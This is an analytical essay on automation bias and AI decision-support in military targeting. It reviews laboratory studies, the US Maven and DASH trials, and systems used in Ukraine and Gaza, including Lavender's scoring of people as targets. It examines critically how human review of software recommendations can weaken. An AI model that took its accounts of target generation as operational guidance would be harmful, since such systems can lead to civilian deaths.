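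On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. They relied on it too much even though they underrated it, which is another reason to be wary of surveys that ask officers how far they trust AI.

Students who believed the aid had got more events wrong seem to have made fewer errors themselves. In Skitka's table of correlations, students' errors are negatively correlated with the share of events they believed the aid had got wrong. Skitka writes the opposite, that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the result in the table is more plausible.

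### Redirecting a missile

Controlling the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can be redirected in flight, is closer to the work of a headquarters. When a new target appears, the controller has to choose which missile to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend one.

Sixty-four University of Virginia students trained for about an hour and a half, then each made two decisions using a printed table of missiles and targets. For one of the decisions, circles beside the candidate missiles showed the software's rating of how well each missile suited the target. For half the students, intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account made its recommendation wrong.

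Students decided faster with the recommendations but were not significantly more accurate. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. Wrong recommendations didn't slow them down, so there is no sign that they stopped to think when a recommendation conflicted with the intelligence.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.024 suggests. Each student made only one decision with the software's help. The test is meant for pairs of answers from the same people, but right and wrong advice seem to have gone to different students. Cummings and Guerlain didn't measure workload, and they say the accuracy results do not establish cause and effect.

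Still, the set-up is a useful variation on the warehouse case, in which the officer never received the report of a food market. These students had the information the software lacked, but some of them apparently followed the ranking anyway. Adding the missing report to the folder may therefore not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

Cummings and Guerlain chose to automate only the search. Software would find every missile with enough fuel and a suitable warhead, and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. Cummings later described a computer simulator that divided the controller's attention between two screens, which a sheet of paper cannot do. One screen showed a map of all the missiles and targets, and the other showed the retargeting decisions and related messages.

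### How researchers measure workload

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 percent of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

After finishing a task, people rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. On the performance scale, a high rating means they think they did badly. *An examination of the interrelationships among NASA-TLX dimensions utilizing the DEMATEL method* explains how the ratings become one score. For each of the 15 possible pairs of items, the person picks the one that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times the person picked it, divided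 by 15.

Suppose a targeting officer answers as follows after a shift.

| | Rating | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

Multiplying each rating by the number beside it, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives a workload score of 71. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the plain average of the six ratings, known as the Raw TLX, which is 55 for the same officer. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way.

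Answers to the workload questionnaire depend on what people remember and what they count as demanding. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which workload scores rose when a robot's display explained more of its reasoning. The rise came mainly from ratings of physical demand, perhaps because participants counted the extra reading as physical work.

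Other methods measure workload without asking people about it. In a secondary-task test, people do a simpler second task, such as answering messages, alongside the main one. Slower answers suggest that they have less attention to spare. The joystick in the flight experiment worked in much the same way. Researchers also record physiological signals. Eye trackers show how long people look at each part of a display, and *EEG Theta Power Activity Reflects Workload among Army Combat Drivers* links workload to theta waves, one of the rhythms in the brain's electrical activity.

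These signals can pick up changes during a task that a person has forgotten by the end of it. But they can't show whether the effort was useful. An officer who looks at a photograph for twenty seconds may be checking it carefully or may not understand it.

### When an aid makes the work easier

*Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (Frame et al., *Military Psychology*, 2024) is about planning routes for gathering intelligence. Planners have to consider the distances between sites and when they can collect at each one, and new requests may arrive partway through an operation. Participants chose truck routes on maps of varying difficulty.

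In the first of two experiments, each map showed two routes, one for each truck, and participants picked the best overall plan. Those who used the decision aid tended to adopt more heuristic strategies (rules of thumb), and these strategies led to better routes. In the second experiment, each map showed one route, and participants chose the best two in sequence. The aid improved their decisions directly and lowered the workload they reported.

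Workload may have been lower because choosing in sequence requires people to remember one route while they judge the next, and an aid can take over some of that remembering. The first experiment is evidence against the idea that mental shortcuts are always a symptom of automation bias, since a good shortcut saves effort and gives a better answer. The danger arises when an officer's shortcut is to accept the recommendation and the recommendation is wrong.

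How much an aid helps seems to depend heavily on how much of the work it takes over. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified targets in pictures from drones with different levels of automation. They performed better, with less stress and a lower workload, at the two higher levels, where they only approved or vetoed the drone's choices. Advice relieved them much less when they still had to classify each target themselves. One participant explained, "I still have to manually check the picture". Stress was slightly higher when people could only veto a choice than when the drone waited for consent.

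This result suggests that it is hard to have officers examine every target and also feel less burdened, because the relief came mostly from no longer identifying targets themselves. That division of labour is sensible if the drone's choices are reliable, but it changes the officer's role from identifying targets to approving them.

Some decision aids do not measurably reduce workload. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* reports a simulation of emergency trauma care, which, like targeting, is done under time pressure. The average workload score was 35.0 in 30 scenarios with the software and 34.7 in 10 without it. With so few scenarios, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

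A decision aid can also increase workload. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, about 50 people defended a simulated warship against aircraft, some with a tool for detecting changes on the display. Those with the tool reported a higher workload and their ship took more hits, but they did not classify aircraft significantly better or worse. The tool may have given them one more thing to monitor.

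Fatigue complicates these findings. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats with and without a system that pointed out possible targets. The system didn't improve detection at times of day when they were alert. When they were tired, detection held up with the system, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired analyst using such a system may therefore give a commander more assurance than the evidence supports.

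### Why missing errors can feel like less work

Officers who stop checking will usually report less workload. The questionnaire also distorts the results because people's ratings of their own performance count towards the workload score. An officer who has approved a wrong target without noticing will think she did well, which lowers her score. A colleague who finds the mistake, doubts the rest of the folder and runs out of time may rate herself poorly and report a high workload. A headquarters that judged the software by workload scores alone would prefer the first officer's shift.

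*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* uses signal detection theory to measure separately how well people can tell good advice from bad (sensitivity, or d′) and how readily they agree with advice in general (bias, or c). Counting correct decisions doesn't distinguish the two when the software is usually right.

In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. One officer accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. A second officer accepts 98 percent of the right ones and 78 percent of the wrong ones. The standard formula gives both officers the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 1.28, and the second is just more inclined to agree.

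| | Careful officer | Agreeable officer |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 810 | 882 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 50 | 22 |
| Correct decisions | 860 | 904 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 | 78 |

The officer who agrees more readily makes more correct decisions but also accepts 50 percent more bad recommendations. If 99 percent of the software's recommendations were right, her lead would grow from 44 correct decisions to about 76. Better software therefore increases the advantage of agreeing, and people will learn to agree unless somebody also counts the wrong recommendations they accept.

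Research on automation bias fits this account. *What is Human in Judgment?*, the West Point study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), cites a systematic review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. Users presumably keep checking an aid that sometimes performs badly. But deliberately making targeting software less accurate would probably introduce more errors than the extra checking would catch.

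The effort of checking, which Lyell and Coiera call verification complexity, also matters. Skitka tested a case in which checking takes almost no effort. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down, in 18 versions of the problem.

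Students in the scenario favoured neither source on average and generally followed whichever was more reliable, even when the stakes were high. Students in the flight simulator had followed most of the wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were perfect. Most likely they often hadn't looked at the gauges, since the students in the scenario, who had both readings in front of them, weighed them sensibly. But the simulator students also had a joystick to distract them, and people under pressure may look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

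Checking a target folder can take half an hour, compared with a second to read a gauge. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) gave 247 people recruited online the laborious task of checking delivery plans from four simulated programs, whose plans achieved 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent of the best possible result. Participants had a map, a table of each region's value and no time limit.

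Participants noticed which programs were poor and trusted them less, but they still produced worse plans with the flawed programs than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the flawed plan, meaning that their own answers shifted towards it even though they doubted it.

Anchoring is plausible, but the experiment had no group that planned without help. People who receive a perfect plan can score full marks by leaving it unchanged, so they would do better than the others even without anchoring. The effect was also small. The program's accuracy explained 3 to 4 percent of the variation in people's results on the first two maps and had no significant effect on the last two.

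The average scores are more worrying because they suggest that checking improved the plans by only a few points. Participants' average scores on the four maps ranged from 72.5 to 76.9 percent, while the four programs averaged 70 percent. This comparison assumes that both figures use the same scale and that each program appeared equally often. The people who said they were most familiar with algorithms trusted the programs more and did worse. Unlike Horowitz and Kahn's background score, this measure of familiarity was entirely self-reported, and some participants may have overrated their knowledge.

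Explanations meant to make checking easier also take effort to read. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people looked for a hostile ship with help from an automated aid. Their response times suggested that they read the aid's explanations, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate. This may be because they were already using their working memory to track the ships' earlier moves.

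Some experimenters now test whether people accept advice for the right reason. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* counts a correct acceptance only if the participant also judged correctly whether the information behind the advice was accurate, so participants can't get a high score by agreeing with everything.

### One person or two

One of these experiments tested whether a second person protects against a machine's mistakes. Skitka ran a shorter version of the flight task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, all with the aid. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems to simulate other duties.

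On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six events on which the aid was silent and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and people working alone. Telling students that they must check the aid didn't help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to its messages. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed when the aid was silent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published these findings as a journal article.

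A second person watching the same screen helped far less than independent checking would predict. The average miss rate for silent events here was 31 percent, so two people checking independently would both miss only about 10 percent. An improvement of that size should have been easy to detect with 96 crews. Perhaps each student left the watching to the other, or both left it to the aid. The sums may also have kept the co-pilots too busy to help much.

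None of these experiments compared a large staff with a small one. Adding a co-pilot who does arithmetic is very different from cutting a section from twelve officers to four, because the twelve have different specialisms and sources and can argue with each other. To isolate the effect of staff cuts, researchers would have to give a large and a small staff the same software and the same number of recommendations, then count how many planted errors each caught. For now, the effect of smaller staffs on error detection can only be inferred from workload theory and studies of one or two people.

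### Military participants and language models

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, so the amount of evidence on military personnel matters. Kahn and colleagues describe their West Point results as "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". This claim holds only on a narrow reading of "direct".

In the 1990s, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested a prototype decision aid for ships' combat centres with eight expert US Navy tactical officers. They had found that experienced officers sometimes lost situational awareness when using existing systems.

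The closest precedent appears to be *Leading the Convoy*, an undated comparison of 29 members of US special operations forces with 126 students. Each participant chose a convoy route after an automated tool and a human adviser had recommended different ones. The military participants were significantly more likely than the students to take a route that neither had recommended. A smaller share followed the automated tool, but that difference could be due to chance. The military participants also reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX (32, compared with 46 for the students) and saw less risk in the situation.

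*Leading the Convoy* measured which adviser people followed, but not how often they accepted wrong advice. Rejecting both advisers is an improvement only if the third route was better. The soldiers were also about twice the students' age. The West Point experiment randomly varied whether the advice was correct and counted the errors that followed. It may well be the first to do this with a military sample, but earlier studies had examined how military personnel respond to conflicting or automated advice.

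The older experiments are harder to apply to language models. The aid in the flight task gave short instructions that a student could compare with a gauge. A language model that drafts an intelligence summary may make dozens of claims in fluent prose, each needing its own check. Some evidence from medicine suggests that expertise does not fully protect people from accepting a model's errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when a language model gave them wrong advice.

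*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a pilot with four Brazilian Air Force image analysts (two officers and two enlisted personnel). They took a ten-question test on doctrine, wrote a standard report by hand and rated the workload on the Raw TLX. The researchers wanted a baseline for comparison with analysts who have the language model's help, but they have not yet tested that condition.

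## Military exercises on speed, plan quality and headcount

Exercises come closer to a headquarters' real work than simulator studies do, because whole teams of military personnel use software that is under development or already in service. But armed forces run most exercises to improve the software, so the published results mainly cover speed, the number of plans and the number of people. People arguing for smaller staffs often cite the claim that 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched a cell of 2,000, and the results of US Air Force trials of planning software in Las Vegas.

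### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the exercises, soldiers find possible targets, check them, obtain approval and fire, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

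Probasco cites no source for the comparison and does not define performance, which could mean the number of targets handled in a day, the time from detection to strike or the share of strikes that hit the correct target. The corps was a partner in the research. It shared Maven data and gave interviews, and the researchers watched one development exercise in June 2023. The comparison therefore probably came from the corps, which had an interest in the system's success. It may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it.

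The figure of 2,000 probably covers far more than a targeting cell. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, lists 1,966 people in the whole air operations centre in Saudi Arabia on 21 March 2003. The campaign involved more than 41,000 flights over 30 days, and the centre's work included planning strikes and managing airspace. Only 156 missions were against time-sensitive targets, such as Iraqi leaders, and another 686 were against other targets that came up at short notice, for a total of about 28 a day. The count of 1,966 is close to Probasco's "more than two thousand" but not an exact match, which suggests, but does not prove, that Probasco's figure refers to the whole centre.

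The 2003 cell itself may have been about as small as the Army's. The U.S. Air Force article *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes such a cell in an air operations centre as a "25-person team", although it may concern a different operation. If the 2003 cell was that size, comparing the two cells would show a reduction from 25 people to 20.

That comparison would be unfair to Maven if the 25 relied on hundreds of colleagues for work that the software now does. But the Army's 20 also had help from outside the cell. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises and taught them to use it. Others collected the satellite images and trained the detection models. A fair comparison would count supporting staff on both sides or on neither.

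The conditions also differed, since the 2003 cell worked in a real war, where a mistake could kill civilians or friendly troops, while the corps fired at practice targets. Even if the two cells were equally fast, the smaller one may not have been able to handle as many targets at once. Probasco concludes that Scarlet Dragon achieved "an efficiency comparable to" the best in recent history with 2,000 fewer staff. If total output had stayed the same, output per person would have risen a hundredfold, so by "efficiency" Probasco probably means something closer to speed.

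Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* strengthened the comparison by claiming that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload", which Probasco did not write. The article also gives a more specific measure from the corps' deputy commander. In late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open in a satellite image, and the system passed the target to a Marine missile unit. This "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, but by 2024 it took less than a minute.

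Cutting the transfer from 743 minutes to one is a real gain, because a truck can drive a long way in 12 hours. But the comparison measures how fast data moves once someone has a target, and an inflatable tank in the open needs much less judgement than a warehouse that might hold food. If a review takes 15 minutes, the total falls from 758 minutes to 16, and nearly all of what remains is review. A commander who wants to go faster still will then try to shorten the review.

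CSIS repeated the 20-versus-2,000 comparison in 2026 as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity but gave no newer count. The comparison supports the conclusion that a small cell can run a fast targeting process in an exercise, but it is poor evidence of how many people a headquarters could do without in a war.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The Air Force trials are two-week sprints called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each one, several companies and a team of military programmers build software for one part of the job of an air battle manager, who directs aircraft and other forces during an operation. Battle managers work through simulated problems with and without the software, while the developers watch and revise it.

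*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first sprint, held in April 2025. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing whose squadron hosts the trials. The software had to propose what could and should be done about something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Battle managers first worked without the software and then used it on similar problems. Average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

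The order of the two phases favours the software, because the battle managers had already practised when they began to use it. However, practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain. The claim about errors is less reassuring if it refers to the error rate, because a team that produces more solutions at the same error rate also produces more wrong ones, which somebody has to find. For example, if two of ten solutions are wrong without the software, six of thirty would be wrong with it.

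The task in the second sprint, DASH 2, held in July 2025, was to match weapons to targets, which the Maven Smart System also does. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), based partly on a reporter's visit, describes tools that took in each task and ranked the available weapons, often with reasons. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, explained that matching by hand is slow because a strike might need a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them.

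According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the machines generated options in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many as people working without them. The third sprint, DASH 3, followed in September and covered complete courses of action, including support such as refuelling. In May 2026, a larger trial called MASH combined tools for all three tasks.

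The reported gain in speed depends heavily on the method of calculation. The largest figure, a 400-fold gain in time per plan, comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which used numbers Major General Robert Claude gave reporters about DASH 2. Software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, or one every 0.8 seconds, while people generated three in about 16 minutes, or one every 320 seconds.

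| Trial | Comparison | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | A team's average decision time with and without software | 7 times |
| DASH 2 | Recommendations, as the trial's director reported them | 16 times |
| DASH 2 | Eight seconds for a set of plans, against 16 minutes | 120 times |
| DASH 2 | Plans per minute | 400 times |
| DASH 3 | Less than one minute for plans, against about 19 minutes | More than 19 times |
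| MASH | Tasks one team finished in about an hour | 5 or 6 times |

The smallest gains, in the first and last rows, come from people working with the software, while most of the others describe the software's output alone. The tasks differed, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But software that produces plans 400 times faster will probably not speed up a headquarters' decisions by as much if officers still read the plans.

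### Three hundred options for each problem

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 2.5 hours to review those for one problem. Reviewing all 20 problems would take 50 hours, so 50 officers would have to read without a break to keep up with one tool. People wrote three plans themselves in 16 minutes, about a ninth of the time it would take to read 300 solutions.

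Nobody expects an officer to read all 300 plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, argues that having many options helps because a situation can change. A bomber might approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling or protection. If one route closes, another is ready. This is a good reason to generate many plans, but the total does not show how many of them differ in more than small details.

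The officer will mostly read the top of the ranked list. Reading five options at 30 seconds each takes two and a half minutes, which is manageable if those five are sound.

Some of the plans had errors that were hard to see. Claude told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an example in which the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. Cloud can block the heat that such a sensor detects. The plan names a real weapon and a real target, so it looks sensible unless the reader compares the sensor type with the forecast. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than obvious ones and take more expertise to correct.

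Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better. That is reasonable for a prototype. The Air Force also reported that the software was about as accurate as people, but it wrote hundreds of plans while people wrote three, so a similar error rate would still produce many more faulty plans.

Ohlund said that about 70 percent of the options from one company's tool were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of 300 options are bad. If one change could have fixed at least two-thirds of the bad options, those options probably had the same cause.

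Errors with a common cause are easy to fix once someone finds them, but until then, reading more options protects an officer less than it seems to. If errors fell at random on 30 percent of the options, the chance that all of the top five were bad would be about one in 400. But if the software doesn't account for cloud and also tends to recommend infrared weapons, all five may fail for the same reason, and their agreement will make the choice look safe.

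### Ninety-seven percent against forty-eight

DASH 3 produced the most impressive result for plan quality. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", and that the software took less than a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the standard. Richards and Arrington cite this trial in their case for a smaller staff.

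Richards and Arrington explain the standard as essentially whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan can meet it and still be a bad idea. For example, a strike on the warehouse would be viable if the aircraft had enough fuel and the right bomb, regardless of what was inside.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, but neither Henley nor the press coverage identifies the judges. It would help to know whether they could tell which plans came from software, since a neatly formatted plan may look more competent than one a captain typed in a hurry. It would also help to know how many plans they scored, since the best tool's 97 percent could mean one failure in 33 plans or about 90 in 3,000.

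The comparison also sets the best machine against people in general, since seven teams built tools and the published figure is for the winner. If all seven tools were equally good, with 80 percent of their plans valid in the long run, and each produced 30 plans in the trial, the best score would typically be about 90 percent through luck alone. Such luck is far too small to explain a gap between 48 and 97, but the 97 may still overstate the winning tool's quality, and it is not evidence about the other six.

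An Air Force choosing software has good reason to look at the best tool, but it should compare that tool with its best planners, or at least with planners working in their own field. In an interview in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explains that the participants were not the best planners and were not working only in their own field. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space systems and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers gave participants about 20 pages to read beforehand, set a one-hour time limit and deliberately put them under pressure during the trial.

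People often forgot or misremembered what they had read. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. This is a real advantage, and officers at war would also face unfamiliar problems with too little time. The trial is therefore decent evidence that software can help people in those conditions. It is much weaker evidence that software plans better than an experienced staff with its usual tools, which the participants could not use because the trial was unclassified.

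Ohlund said that before timing began, the winning company had "normalized all the data", adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. The time of less than a minute excludes this work. A headquarters would also need people to do it, and to redo it when the enemy's equipment or the commander's guidance changed. Those posts would offset some of the reduction in planners.

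Better data systems could take over some of that preparation. But Mohan told DefenseScoop that tools in DASH 2 sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force needed to organise its data better. Messages from a real battle are likely to be less tidy than those in a trial.

Weather was also largely missing from the software's task in DASH 3. The simulation could not represent it fully, so people added events such as closed airfields by hand. The 97 percent result therefore does not show that developers had solved the problem of infrared weapons and cloud. Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that are invented or irrelevant to the problem. The infrared plan was not a hallucination in this sense, but it would still have failed.

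Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps that lead to an executable plan in the Air Force's model of battle management. If every step took 19 minutes, all 13 would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would save 7 percent of that time. The Air Force intends to build software for the other steps too. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Joining the tools together in 2026

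The MASH trial in May 2026 moved in that direction. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes work passing through three programs, often from different companies. The first recommends what to do about a target, the second ranks the means of doing it, and the third adds the supporting forces. Space Force personnel took part alongside Air Force battle managers.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier. With the software, the team finished five or six in the same time, or roughly ten minutes each. This is one officer's estimate, and during that week the team had practised and the developers had improved their tools. It is still more useful than a count of plans per second because it seems to include the time people spent on the work.

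The other published results lack detail. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that data analysis was still under way and that initial trends showed much faster decisions. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of plans in the second week, but Henley gives no figures.

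Chaining programs makes errors more likely. If each of three programs is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. Each would have to be right 99 percent of the time for all three to be right 97 percent of the time. A later program might catch an earlier one's mistake, but it might also build a convincing plan on it. An officer who sees only the finished plan then has to work out which program went wrong.

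### Did anyone catch the bad plans?

The best measure of human review in these trials would be the difference between the software's accuracy and the team's. If 70 percent of a tool's plans are valid, but 95 percent of the plans officers choose from its list are, their review greatly improves the result. If only 71 percent of the chosen plans are valid, their approval is close to nominal, even if they seem to read carefully.

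The Air Force probably has much of the data for this calculation. It scored the plans in DASH 3 for validity, and in DASH 2 it compared people working alone with people using software. But the published accuracy figures are for software or for people alone. Neither the Air Force's announcements nor the coverage in Breaking Defense, DefenseScoop or The War Zone reports how often operators caught or accepted a bad recommendation, though technical reports from the Air Force Research Laboratory might.

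Cognitive load is a similar case. The laboratory's human performance specialists collected workload data in DASH 2. The Department of War announced that the findings confirmed AI can speed up decisions while "keeping humans at the center of the process", but its announcement gave no workload figures. After another sprint in July 2026, Frost said that a well-designed team of people and software can "effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". Henley quotes this in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* but doesn't say how much was freed or what the operators did with it. They might have used it to check the plans, or to take on more tasks, as Sochia's team did.

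Operators seem to notice some failures. In Scarlet Dragon, according to Probasco, soldiers saw that bad weather was making an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when their accuracy dropped. People with calibrated trust should behave this way, but Probasco does not count the failures that nobody noticed. Soldiers can also check a detector's labels against the image, but they have no equivalent image for checking a plan for future action.

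First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it more. Nguyen called some of its outputs "80% solutions" that gave people a good foundation to build on. Using drafts this way is sensible if the officer can tell what is missing. The reported results do not show whether the participants whose trust grew most were also the best at finding the gaps.

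Detection rates from trials like these would probably be higher than in routine use. In MASH, the organisers asked operators to act as expert evaluators and look for limitations, with the developers sitting behind them. An officer on a night shift six months after the software enters service would be trying to get through the queue. The software may also be better by then. At 97 percent validity, about one plan in 33 would be bad, and people tend to check less when an aid is consistently accurate.

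Air Force officers disagree somewhat about how ambitious the software should be. Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of buying the service's battle-management systems, favoured narrow uses, at least at first. He reasoned that with a narrow task, people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can check them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Ohlund wants computers to consider every possible effect across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, and to offer the right commander the best set of options.

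Both aims make sense, but they conflict. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, said that when something needs investigating, a reconnaissance aircraft comes to mind first, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. Software that suggests the satellite is useful because the operator would not have thought of it. But Mucheberger also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he would find it hard to notice if the satellite was the wrong choice.

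## Decision-support AI in Ukraine, Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Published accounts of the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Somalia and Iran give some evidence of how officers review machine advice under pressure. The software ranges from shared maps in Ukraine to programs in Gaza that score individual people. Exercises put no civilians at risk, and their organisers can find out afterwards which plans were bad. In a war, outsiders rarely know which recommendations came from software, and even the headquarters may never learn which were wrong.

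### Ukraine: shared maps and tired commanders

Ukraine's Delta platform is mainly a shared map, which the defence ministry created with NATO partners and launched in February 2023. It gives commanders real-time battlefield information, which they combine with other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review of developments up to September 2024, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) found it unclear how often Ukrainian forces used Delta and with what results.

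Other Ukrainian tools pass on targets. With Kropyva, which 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use, a scout enters an enemy position on a tablet and the app sends it to the nearest artillery battery. Griselda gathers information from satellites, drones, social networks and hacked databases. A Ukrainian minister wrote that 28 seconds pass between information appearing in Griselda and someone receiving it. Like the US Army's "digital target pass", the 28-second figure measures how fast data moves and doesn't show how long anyone spends judging it.

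Nadibaidze and colleagues give no review times or rejection rates for Ukrainian officers. Some of these tools may not use AI, and some experts describe them as "traditional software". Palantir's chief executive claimed that his company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but he has an interest in promoting it.

Russia has reportedly begun to roll out a comparable system called Svod. According to *The Autonomous Conductor?*, a spring 2026 article by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, Svod seems designed to combine data from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. It is less centralised than some systems Western armies have tried to build. Russia developed it partly because its officers often failed to make timely decisions in individual engagements.

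Moving decisions closer to the front means fewer of them have to wait for a general. But a battalion has a much smaller staff than a division, so fewer specialists can question the system's output. It is also unclear how well Svod works in practice. In 2018 Russian media reported that the army would adopt an earlier command system, Acacia-M, by the end of 2019. During the invasion, Russian military commentators were still debating whether the army could use such systems efficiently.

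Project Ploughshares argues that years of continuous fighting have placed a heavy cognitive load on commanders, and that this is one reason armies look for technical help. That is plausible, but the article gives no measurements of the load or of any relief from software. The effect would also be hard to measure later, because if the most overloaded headquarters adopt the software first, its users could be more tired than other officers even if it helps them.

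### Gospel and Lavender

In Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to produce targets as well as to display them. The fullest accounts are two press investigations based largely on anonymous sources. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, draws on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

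Before the war, the IDF kept a "target bank" of precise locations. Analysts needed at least two independent sources for each entry, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the IDF bombed so fast that the bank ran low on targets. The IDF turned to Gospel, which searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military targets.

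Lavender recommends people as targets, scoring almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, as can frequent changes of address or phone number. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people the army had marked, and sent an alert when they entered their family homes.

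Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day. That is about 730 times the earlier rate, and no army could increase its number of senior officers and lawyers to match. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the signals intelligence unit behind these programs, had already described people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, in a book published under a pen name. If an army sees approval as a bottleneck, it has a reason to shorten the review as well as the search.

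### Twenty seconds, three minutes or five hours

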